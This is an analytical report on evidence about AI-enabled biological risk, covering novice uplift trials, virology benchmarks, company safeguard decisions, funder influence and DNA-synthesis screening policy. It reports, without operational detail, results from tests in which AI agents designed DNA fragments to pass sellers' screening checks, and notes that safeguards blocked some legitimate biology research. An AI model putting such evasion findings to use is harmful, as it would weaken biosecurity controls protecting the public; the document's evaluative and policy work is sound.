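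Their finding partly supports Ouagrham-Gormley, who had argued that novices can't tell when a chatbot's advice is wrong, but it weakens the broader argument that a lack of manual skill will stop novices, whatever information the models give them. SecureBio's Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) had challenged that broader argument directly about a week earlier in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, and that inexperience is therefore a poor safeguard.

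The trial gives that argument mixed support. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells, a skill the trial's planners had expected to depend heavily on a mentor. Yet only nine of 153 participants managed all three core tasks. A real attacker would also have to equip and stock a laboratory and combine the separate tasks into a single project, neither of which the participants had to do. But a real attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks.

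Two organisations funded by people worried about biological risk concluded that a reassuring result was less reassuring than it had first seemed, and they had proper grounds for doing so. They had new evidence from the notebooks and from the performance of newer models, and they identified a particular error in the original count. Their funding may make some readers suspicious, but it would be more troubling if they had kept citing the gains and ignored the main result.

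### The Los Alamos pilot

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory, ran a much smaller trial with its own research money. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. They got two attempts at a harmless three-day task.

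On the first attempt, three of the five people with the chatbot finished, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, four people with the chatbot and three without it had finished. Laboratory tests confirmed that three people in the chatbot group and two in the other had made the intended product. With groups this small, chance alone would give the chatbot group a lead of at least four to three about half the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the difference.

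Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledged this and called the study a pilot. They doubt that significance tests suit such trials, because people vary widely and trials large enough to be conclusive are hard to run. They would rather record exactly where a chatbot helps or misleads. In an earlier version of their set-up, the chatbot could see and talk, and it repeatedly told people to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

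Detailed observation of this kind is useful, as the later reanalysis of the Boston trial showed, but it can't replace a comparison of success rates, because a chatbot that helps at one step and misleads at the next may leave people no better off.

The pilot matters to the question of influence mostly because a government laboratory with its own reasons to care about weapons paid for it, though OpenAI provided access to its models and technical help. The laboratory still chose a lone, unskilled person to represent an attacker.

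### Newer models

Four new leading models came out while the Boston trial was running, according to an essay published by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems. The essay's author, Luca Righetti, was one of the trial's two senior researchers. He proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker written tests that companies run on each new model.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection AI, describes a trial of a newer model that involved no laboratory work. A small number of novices had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous laboratory project, using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. One participant's result was far from the rest, and the company concluded only that neither model gives novices material uplift. Even that is hard to establish from this design, because every participant had a model. The trial could show which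 model was more helpful, but not how much either adds to what novices can do with the internet alone.

Amazon's 2026 study included a group with only public tools, and confirmed no material uplift in biological planning. Reflection AI is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, and Active Site intends to repeat its own. The forecasters who had seen the 2025 results expected only a modest change. Their median forecast was that 7% of the chatbot group would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected after overestimating the chatbots the first time.

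### Who paid, and what they could have blocked

Three funders paid for the Boston trial: the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, an American foundation that funds work in many fields. There appears to be no public record of what result any of them expected. A null result was presumably less welcome to Sentinel Bio than to the AI companies behind the Forum.

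The Forum and Sentinel Bio held two of the ten seats on the advisory board that authorised publication, and Packard held none. No funder had authority over the design. The board also included Kathleen Vogel, who studies the tacit knowledge that novices lack. A funder seeking an alarming result would probably not have wanted her on the board.

Staff from SecureBio, RAND and six AI companies helped design and run the trial, and many of the people who helped came from the same small circle as before. One was Anjali Gopal, by then at Anthropic, who had been lead author of the 2023 study of the altered Llama. So at least some of the researchers whom critics had accused of producing propaganda were willing to help with a proper test.

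The trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti compares this with $2.9 million for the LAB-Bench test questions and thinks the trial should have happened earlier. He thinks the main obstacle was finding people who could run it, since the work took a team of four more than a year. Cost alone can't explain the delay, because $1.9 million is less than 2% of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on biosecurity in 2026.

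Active Site had an interest in showing that more trials were needed, because it runs them and was seeking support for more. Almost any result could have helped it make that case. A large effect would have justified closer monitoring, and a null result with 2025 models left open what 2026 models could do. Its calls for further trials should therefore be read with some care, but this interest is not a reason to doubt the figures. The team registered its plans in advance and published its analysis code.

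The funders paid for a fair test, and its null result came out about six months after the last session. This is evidence against the claim that they wanted only alarming findings, though it would be stronger if Sentinel Bio had been the only funder.

### Novices in every trial

The funders may have chosen the wrong question, even though an unwelcome answer was published. Reflection AI's participants and those in Boston, at Los Alamos and in the computer-based study were all novices. Amazon required participants to have some scientific training but excluded anyone who had finished a biology degree.

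Philanthropic funders can't be the whole reason, because a government laboratory and two AI companies made much the same choice. Gupta and colleagues also point to the safety policies of the big AI developers, which largely define the danger as help for non-experts. A company therefore has to test non-experts to find out whether a model exceeds the limit in its own policy. Novices are also easier to study. Righetti notes that experts are harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define when a team is attempting something new than when it is following an established method.

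He says the Boston trial directly tested only one threat model, though he thinks it tells us something about others, and he wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now. Chan and colleagues argue that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from chatbots than novices do, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. They expect state programmes to gain less in relative terms, since they already have skilled staff. But a small improvement for such a programme could matter more than a large one for a beginner, and a trial with 153 novices can't measure how much a state programme would gain.

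## Benchmarks and evaluations of AI models

The Boston trial took more than a year, and a company about to release a model can't wait that long. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI gave SecureBio one week to test GPT-5.5 before its release. Companies therefore rely heavily on benchmarks, which are quicker evaluations that use a fixed set of questions or tasks and a scoring rule. Developers can run a benchmark on every new model and compare its score with those of earlier models. AI companies and philanthropists have both paid for the main biological benchmarks, and companies now include the scores in the documents that explain their safety decisions.

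### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, the questions had to be important for competent laboratory work and hard to answer by searching the web, and other experts reviewed them. The questions cover virology methods that could be misused, but SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material.

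People taking the test see a list of statements and must select all the correct ones and no others. If a question has five statements, there are 31 possible selections, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists.

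The experts scored low partly because the scoring rule gives no credit to a virologist who judges four out of five statements correctly. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) points out that some questions are also so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on. o3 outscored 94% of virologists on this test, which is impressive but doesn't mean that it could do those virologists' jobs.

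Scores have risen since:

| Test-taker | Date of result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | April 2025 | 22.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% |
| Anthropic Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 56% |
| Anthropic Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% |

SecureBio reported the GPT-5.6 figure in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and Anthropic reported its own models' scores. Gaps of a few points mean little, because Mythos 5's score changed to 59% when Anthropic updated the software that runs the test. In November 2026, Reflection AI's Beam scored 52% on the questions without images, level with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*. Experts scored 21.1% on those questions.

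*The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, well before o3, matched the median virologist on this test. But novices who used the leading chatbots of mid-2025 did no better overall in the Boston laboratory than novices without them. A model can evidently outscore most virologists on the test without making a novice much better at laboratory work.

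AI companies paid for the test through the Frontier Model Forum's grant programme, and Open Philanthropy funded supporting work. In March 2025 it gave $37,000 to measure how well virologists do when they work as a group, according to its *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*. It also gave $18,550 for a website that tracks models' scores. A group can pool its knowledge, so the $37,000 study set a tougher standard for the models, and a funder that wanted only alarming comparisons would have had little reason to pay for it.

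Open Philanthropy's larger contribution was to SecureBio itself, including $4 million over three years for general support. General support can pay for any of an organisation's work, so one can't tell from the grant records how much of the money went into the virology test. SecureBio has since gained other sources of income. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists a new multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, further grants from the companies' Forum, licence fees from AI companies, and contracts with American and European government bodies.

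### ABC-Bench

A model that answers questions well may still be unable to carry out a task. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools and work through several steps on their own. The agents had to design DNA fragments that fit together, design fragments that would pass the checks DNA sellers run on orders, and write code for a laboratory robot. The researchers, from SecureBio and Active Site, compared eight models with people who had a biology doctorate or equivalent experience, and at least two years of programming experience.

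| Task | Experts' average | Range of models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 33% (12 people) | 70–100% |
| Passing the sellers' checks | 22% (13 people) | 39–78% |
| Programming a robot | 20% (9 people) | 51–100% |

These figures leave out refusals. Three of the eight models refused the second task every time and a fourth refused it more than 90% of the time, so the range for that task covers only the other four. The models did worst on that task, which had no published method to follow. In a separate laboratory check, an older OpenAI model wrote code for a robot, which correctly assembled harmless DNA in all three attempts after a human assistant had passed error messages back to the model.

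Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may favor the models. Every task was a coding problem, although biologists normally design DNA with dedicated software or by hand. Some of the experts' errors were programming errors. The experts were paid $200 per task for up to five hours' work and received no early feedback. The results are good evidence that agents can do this work, but only nine to 13 people attempted each task, so they are weak evidence of how agents rank against biologists in general.

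Sentinel Bio, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and "additional collaborator organizations" paid for ABC-Bench. The paper should have named the additional organisations, because readers would want to know if a company whose models were compared had helped pay for the benchmark.

### From score to safeguard

In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a document describing the models' tests and safeguards. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger restrictions for general release. Anthropic's safety policy requires special protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known biological or chemical weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic calls this threshold CB-1.

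Three sets of automated tests are relevant to that threshold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5 scored 56%, while virologists averaged 22.1%. Anthropic treats any score at or above the virologists' average as notable. On two long virology tasks with a pass mark of 0.80, the model scored 0.77 and 0.91. SecureBio's test measures whether a model can get past DNA sellers' checks. Mythos 5 succeeded for two of ten pathogens, while Anthropic's lower level of concern requires success for all ten.

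AI companies paid SecureBio to build a test, SecureBio measured how virologists scored on it, and Anthropic adopted the virologists' average as its warning level. A score above that level then counted in favour of restricting a commercial product. Anthropic applied the protections, which include automatic filters on conversations and security against theft of the model.

But the high virology score probably didn't change the decision. Anthropic wrote that the automated tests lent "some support" to the decision and were one indicator among several. The company would have applied the protections unless it had compelling evidence that they weren't needed. A very low score might have been part of that evidence.

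Earlier decisions followed similar reasoning. When Anthropic first activated this level of protection, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could no longer clearly rule out the danger. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its "High" biological risk rating as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm (OpenAI, *ChatGPT agent*). In July 2026, it gave all three GPT-5.6 models the same rating (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

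Benchmarks have less influence on the harder question of whether a model can replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 could not. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees, but objects that the judgement may depend on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of it. Anthropic plans to stop reporting SecureBio's DNA-ordering test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in biology.

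### What the tests leave out

In June 2025, Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, examined the biological tests of eight AI companies. They thought the Virology Capabilities Test was substantially more informative than two other common benchmarks, LAB-Bench and a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. One part of LAB-Bench, for instance, asks a model to find errors planted in a published laboratory protocol, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

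Critics mainly objected that the tests covered too little of what an attacker would have to do. A written test can't measure manual skill, and AI companies' own trials with people were often text-based too. An attacker would also need a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. The tests barely covered these obstacles, if at all. A model that passed therefore had useful knowledge, but the tests didn't establish whether someone could use it to carry out an attack.

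Ho and Berg did not think this ruled out the danger. In their reading, virologists treat manual skill as one of several obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but judged Anthropic largely justified in its precautions for Claude Opus 4. These positions are compatible because a company may reasonably take precautions against a danger it can't prove.

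They also found many results impossible to interpret. In one Anthropic trial, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the company set its threshold for significant added risk at five times the internet score:

25% × 5 = 125%

That threshold makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic hadn't published the scoring scale. Publishing the scoring range would hardly help an attacker, though some secrecy is necessary to avoid information hazards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) later proposed a standard for reporting such tests more clearly. Two of the eight people who wrote it work at SecureBio, so builders of the tests also helped decide what companies should disclose about them. Their expertise was useful, but the standard would be more credible if critics of benchmarks had also helped write it.

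### Rule-in and rule-out evidence

In its 2026 request for proposals, Coefficient Giving asked for evaluations "credible enough to unambiguously prompt action if they trigger". The first example it listed was a set of "rule-in" evaluations of whether AI models can help experts create new dangerous pathogens.

A good rule-in test rarely gives false alarms, so a positive result makes a danger very likely, but the test may miss many real dangers. A negative result on a good rule-out test makes a danger very unlikely, because the test misses almost nothing, though it may give many false alarms. The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to a rule-out test. A model that knows little virology is unlikely to help an attacker much, while a high score could reflect either real danger or only broad knowledge of virology.

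Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of every 1,000 AI models would give an attacker serious help. A rule-in test triggers for 30% of these dangerous models and 1% of the 800 harmless ones:

200 × 30% = 60 dangerous models trigger it

800 × 1% = 8 harmless models trigger it

60 ÷ (60 + 8) = 88%

A trigger therefore raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 88%. If the test stays silent, 140 dangerous models and 792 harmless ones remain possible:

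140 ÷ (140 + 792) = 15%

Silence lowers the chance only from 20% to 15%, because the test misses most dangerous models. Now take an invented rule-out test that triggers for 98% of dangerous models and half of the harmless ones:

| Invented test | Chance of danger if it triggers | Chance of danger if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-in | 88% | 15% |
| Rule-out | 33% | 1% |

Funding only rule-in tests doesn't bias the evidence as a whole, even though each test can give only strong alarm or weak reassurance. The rule-in test triggers for only 68 models in 1,000, and its rare large increases in concern exactly balance its frequent small decreases. Negative results also add up. Three of them would lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 8% if the tests' misses were independent, though tests by the same team may well miss the same things.

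The evidence becomes biased if people publicise the tests that trigger and ignore those that don't. The request gives applicants some incentive to do this, because Coefficient Giving especially encourages people who will judge their success by a concrete result in the world, and a test that never triggers prompts no action. The request also doesn't ask applicants to say in advance what result should make people less worried.

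The case for rule-in tests is still strong, because companies have already taken precautions without proof, and these have drawbacks. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model in August 2026, so professional biologists couldn't yet use it for their research. A result that convinced sceptics would show whether such drawbacks are justified, unlike another benchmark on which every leading model beats the experts. Such a result could also support more expensive measures.

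A rule-in test also requires stronger evidence than the 2023 chatbot studies did, since almost any knowledgeable model would have looked dangerous in those. Coefficient Giving gave the recent trials with novices as its example of the research it wanted, so it was asking for more studies of a kind that had already produced an unwelcome result in Boston. The Boston trial also shows that a negative result on a rule-in test may settle little, because the trial would usually have missed even a doubling of novices' odds of success.

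Other projects on the list show that the funder was also willing to pay for research that could weaken the case for action. One would measure how fast open models are catching up on specific weapons-related abilities, and might find that they are catching up slowly. Another would examine whether access to particular biological datasets really limits biological AI models, or whether developers could compensate with better models and more computing power. If they could, restricting the data would achieve less than supporters of restrictions hope.

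### From scores to expected deaths

Even a convincing test result leaves a company to decide how much harm is likely to follow. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, proposed a way to estimate it for one threat model, in which a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. He multiplies six quantities:

1. The number of people at each level of scientific training.
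2. The share of them who could make such a virus.
3. The share whom the authorities would fail to stop.
4. The share who would try in a given year.
5. The chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic.
6. The number of deaths if it did.

He then asks how the answer would change if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped people write attack plans that an expert panel rated satisfactory. He estimates that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

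Righetti's estimate of the chance with AI is very uncertain. His 90% range runs from 0.15%, which is also his central estimate without AI, to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower central estimates, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 without AI to 8,000 with it. Righetti values his 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion, the level at which OpenAI's safety policy defines harm as severe. At the same value per death, the reviewers' 6,000 extra deaths come to about $50 billion, below that level. A company could therefore make a different decision depending on which estimates it used.

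The method doesn't start from benchmark scores. It needs to know how many more people could succeed with AI, and a score on the Virology Capabilities Test can't supply that number. The Boston trial gives a rough idea. Among novices with only the internet, 6.6% completed the core tasks, and the highest plausible effect of chatbots was to multiply success by 2.35:

6.6% × 2.35 = 15.5%

That would be a gain of about nine percentage points, just short of Righetti's ten, on tasks easier than making influenza virus. The attack plans in RAND's 2024 study also scored about half of what the study's experts considered satisfactory. Neither study tested the models of late 2026, which might do better.

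Righetti has close career ties to the main funder, Open Philanthropy. He joined it in December 2021, according to Open Philanthropy's *Luca Righetti*, and later moved to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which has received millions of dollars from it. He should have named the report's funder in his acknowledgements but didn't. He did thank people on both sides of the argument over tacit knowledge, including Ouagrham-Gormley and Brent. He also published the reviewers' lower estimates and a web version of the model where readers can enter their own numbers, which makes it easier to check how much his assumptions matter.

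### Would companies have built the tests anyway?

The largest companies probably would have built some evaluations without philanthropic funding, because their safety policies set thresholds for biological danger that they can't apply without measuring their models. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes the company's assessments as ways to estimate when a model becomes "High" risk, and states that they depend on assumptions that are hard to test. OpenAI also had an unpublished test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Anthropic commissioned work from the consultancy Deloitte and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The companies' own Forum paid for the virology test, so that test didn't depend on philanthropists choosing the question.

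It is less likely that every developer would have done the same. In June 2025, Ho and Berg knew of no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk. They also noted that companies have a reason to test or report too little, because a worrying result can delay a product. By February 2026, xAI was among the companies citing SecureBio's tests in their safety documents, according to Mueller and Donoughe. A ready-made test may have made that easier, but xAI had other reasons too. *BioTIER* notes that European rules for general-purpose AI models, which took effect in August 2025, put pressure on developers to formalise their risk assessments.

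Philanthropic money probably made the most difference by sustaining an outside organisation that could test every company's models in the same way. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best models refused more than 90%. OpenAI had little commercial reason to want that comparison published. But SecureBio also earns licence fees from the companies it assesses and relies on them for early access to their models. Philanthropic grants make it less dependent on those companies but more dependent on funders who already believe the danger is serious.

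## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

A company that makes DNA to order can turn down a dangerous order even if the customer learned exactly what to ask for from a chatbot. Screening therefore appeals to people who worry about AI, because it works at a physical step and doesn't depend on a model refusing requests. DNA companies were checking orders, and government advisers were asking for firmer rules, years before Open Philanthropy had a biosecurity programme, which is evidence against the view that philanthropists invented the field's priorities.

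### How screening works

To screen an order, the seller compares the requested sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. The software also flags many harmless orders, so a human expert usually reviews the matches. The seller also checks the customer. Under the main industry protocol, companies supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to laboratories that can show they do legitimate research, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Companies also keep records and can refuse an order or report it to the authorities.

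Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, call synthesis a "key choke point" because it turns a digital design into physical material. They are concerned with biological design tools, but the same reasoning applies to chatbots. But screening only stops people who need a supplier, so it does little against a state programme that can make its own DNA and nothing about natural outbreaks.

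### Who had the idea first

In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook in New York made a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and one of them described it as a warning about terrorism. Blue Heron Biotech, an American company, was among the first to check its orders and agreed to try screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed screening every order. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter bought a fragment of smallpox DNA, designed to be harmless, and had it sent to a house in London.

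Seven companies formed a consortium that summer. They wanted to prevent misuse and to have a say in any regulation before something went wrong. The consortium ran on volunteer labour and eventually lapsed. In 2009 the industry argued over a proposal by two firms to rely on cheap automated checks alone, and the firms backed down after criticism. That November, five companies announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, with a shared protocol for checking orders and customers.

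The US Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2010. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes it as the first from any national government. By 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, had found that most sellers complied.

Proposals to make screening compulsory are just as old. In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended common standards and proposed requiring federally funded researchers to buy from sellers that met them. The Sloan-funded *Synthetic Genomics* report of 2007 listed similar options, including a requirement that companies use approved software. The enforceable rule that the White House issued in November 2026 was close to what the board had proposed 20 years earlier.

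The idea of screening synthetic DNA orders predates Open Philanthropy's funding by about nine years. Epstein and colleagues work at RAND, which has received tens of millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, but the dates are on public record and don't depend on their judgement. An earlier foundation did help keep the idea in circulation, through the Sloan grants.

### SecureDNA and IBBIS

The newer funders mostly paid for tools and for organisations to promote them. The MIT Media Lab, where Kevin Esvelt works, launched SecureDNA in 2019. SecureDNA encrypts both the customer's order and the list of dangerous sequences before comparing them, so customers can keep their designs secret and nobody can use the system to extract the list. Sellers can use it for free.

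Open Philanthropy recommended $890,000 over three years for the Media Lab and partners in Denmark, Israel and the United States to study secure screening methods. Andrew Snyder-Beattie investigated the grant. SecureDNA's other income is harder to trace. Cairn Wiki, a secondary source, reports that SecureDNA listed Open Philanthropy as its only philanthropic collaborator and deliberately avoided government funding. The wiki also reports donations from philanthropists in the United States, Europe and China, which would mean that Open Philanthropy was not the only donor.

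Cairn Wiki counts about another $9.4 million in grants to SecureBio as indirect support, because SecureBio helped run SecureDNA during its development. This overstates spending on screening, because it includes money for SecureBio's other work and general support, such as the grant in Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* (2024).

The other new organisation is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), based in Geneva. In 2020, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the World Economic Forum called for a shared international screening tool. NTI (2024) announced the launch of IBBIS on 15 February 2024, during the Munich meetings. Longterm Wiki lists a $3 million launch grant from Founders Pledge, a smaller funder with an outlook close to Open Philanthropy's. IBBIS released free, open-source screening software in May 2024.

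The people in this field overlap as much as its funders do. Piers Millett, IBBIS's executive director, wrote the 2017 paper on existential risk and biosecurity with Snyder-Beattie. Tessa Alexanian, who built IBBIS's software, moved to Sentinel Bio in November 2026 to run its DNA security programme. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) says that nobody in the world is better suited to the job, which may well be true but also shows how few people do this work.

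The overlap matters most in the research literature. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, write that researchers regard DNA synthesis as the key point at which to intercept misuse. They cite a post by two Sentinel Bio staff members, who had compared screening with more than 200 other physical points of control. The post is a funder's explanation of its own strategy, though the comparison may have been careful. A reader who doesn't follow the citation would take the claim for the independent view of researchers in the field. Mehta and Hopkins work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which is also a large Open Philanthropy grantee.

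Open Philanthropy also paid a publisher $50,400 to make a journal issue on synthetic genomics free to read, with the aim of promoting research on screening, according to its *Mary Ann Liebert Inc Open Source Biosafety Articles*. Nothing about the grant suggests that it changed what anyone wrote.

### From guidance to law

In his executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, President Biden directed federal agencies to fund only researchers who bought DNA from sellers that screen orders. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's complaint, RAND had helped to draft the executive order, so a grantee may have influenced how the requirement reached the president. The White House released the detailed framework on 29 April 2024, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, and researchers were due to comply a year later.

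President Trump withdrew Biden's order in January 2025. On 5 May he signed another, which gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework. He also wanted to extend screening to research without federal funding, which makes up about a quarter of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The deadline passed in August 2025 with no new framework.

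The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, whose screening software the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test. Suppliers must verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, and a later president could revise it.

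Only Congress can close that gap permanently. U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* on 29 January. It would require every company selling synthetic DNA to American customers to screen orders, and would test compliance with audits and simulated attacks, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. A related House bill went to committee on 31 August (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026)). Neither has passed, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. NTI is already asking the next Congress to combine them.

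| Place | Measure | Who must comply | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House policy | Federally funded researchers and their suppliers | Full force in October 2027 |
| United States | Cotton–Klobuchar bill | All companies selling to US customers | Not passed |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Published |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | All companies selling or making synthetic DNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |

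The European proposal is the strictest of these, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. Their count treats a letter from a member of Congress the same as an executive order, but the increase is still large. It came after philanthropists had begun paying for screening work and while concern about AI was growing quickly, so the dates alone can't separate the two causes. The 15-month delay shows a limit to the funders' influence, since their grantees had tools, papers and a presidential order on their side and still couldn't get the White House to meet its own deadline.

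### Who asked for it

Several of the most active advocates of screening were grantees. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised the Cotton–Klobuchar bill the day after the senators announced it. The center had also run a public website to help researchers and companies comply with the 2024 framework. NTI has advocated screening for years, and Esvelt has supported it while leading work that Open Philanthropy paid for.

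The Hopkins center is an unusual case in which a grantee's claims can be compared over time. In 2010 Gigi Gronvall, now one of its senior researchers, welcomed the government's voluntary guidance but argued against calls for stricter oversight. In 2021, after Open Philanthropy's large grants to the center, she testified in favour of a Maryland bill that would have required the state to certify DNA sellers and fine those operating without a certificate.

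There are better explanations for this than the grants, although it looks like the pattern critics describe. In 2018 a Canadian team published its construction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, which many experts had thought infeasible. Synthetic DNA had also become much cheaper. In 2010, one of Gronvall's main objections was to a government database of dangerous sequences, which she thought would be expensive and soon out of date, so she had not ruled out every kind of mandate.

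Many supporters of screening rules did not need these funders' money. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a government body, called for rules, and *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) traces the Cotton–Klobuchar bill partly to the commission's recommendations. Large DNA companies have also endorsed legislation.

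The widest show of support was an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, published on 3 June 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did executives of the DNA companies Twist Bioscience and Ansa. Other signatories included Drew Endy, a co-author of the 2007 Sloan-funded report, and two leaders of Sentinel Bio.

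Companies that are independent of philanthropists can still have their own interests. AI companies were endorsing a rule that would bind another industry, and DNA companies that already screen would benefit if cheaper competitors had to screen too. But these interests have little to do with effective altruism, so the agreement supports the case for screening.

Sceptics of AI risk also support screening. The letter's signatories include Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, and it acknowledges that evidence about the present danger from AI is "genuinely mixed". Steph Batalis, a Georgetown researcher who doubts some of the alarm about AI, pointed out in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that while screening was not mandatory, an attacker might not need to evade it. She thinks closing basic gaps in biosecurity would do the most good.

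Open Philanthropy provided the founding money for Batalis's research centre at Georgetown, so she is an imperfect example of independence from the funders. But the consensus includes people who don't share the funders' fears about AI, which suggests it doesn't depend on accepting those fears.

### Cost, machines and coverage

Companies' oldest complaint about screening is its cost. Experts must review each flagged order, and the price of their time doesn't fall with the price of DNA. *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, published by the Washington think tank IFP, argues that screening therefore takes a growing share of a company's costs and puts careful companies at a disadvantage. This burden is real, but it is also the best argument for requiring every company to screen, because a voluntary system penalises those that do.

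One risk of a universal rule is that small companies can't absorb the cost of compliance as easily as large ones. The free tools from SecureDNA and IBBIS partly address this, and they are probably the most useful thing the philanthropic money paid for. With them, a small seller doesn't have to build its own software and database, but it still has to pay someone to follow up on suspicious orders.

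A second objection concerns benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the biotechnology commission NSCEB, warned that their spread could weaken a system built around a few sellers. Under the new American policy, machines bought with federal money must not run a job unless approved screening software has authorised it. Gronvall objects that the requirement applies only to new machines, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s reporting. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace older ones but doesn't require it.

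The 2007 report had already named owners of these machines as one of three places to intervene. Yet Monrad and colleagues write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing the machines. Sentinel Bio considers this work necessary for its own goals, so the problem received too little attention even within the funders' favourite topic. The reason may be a shortage of people more than a lack of interest, since Sentinel Bio used the same article to ask for someone to take on the work.

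Coverage is the hardest problem to judge. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known sellers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. The others may still screen, and a count of companies gives small and large sellers equal weight. Many of the largest sellers, including the Chinese company BGI, screen voluntarily.

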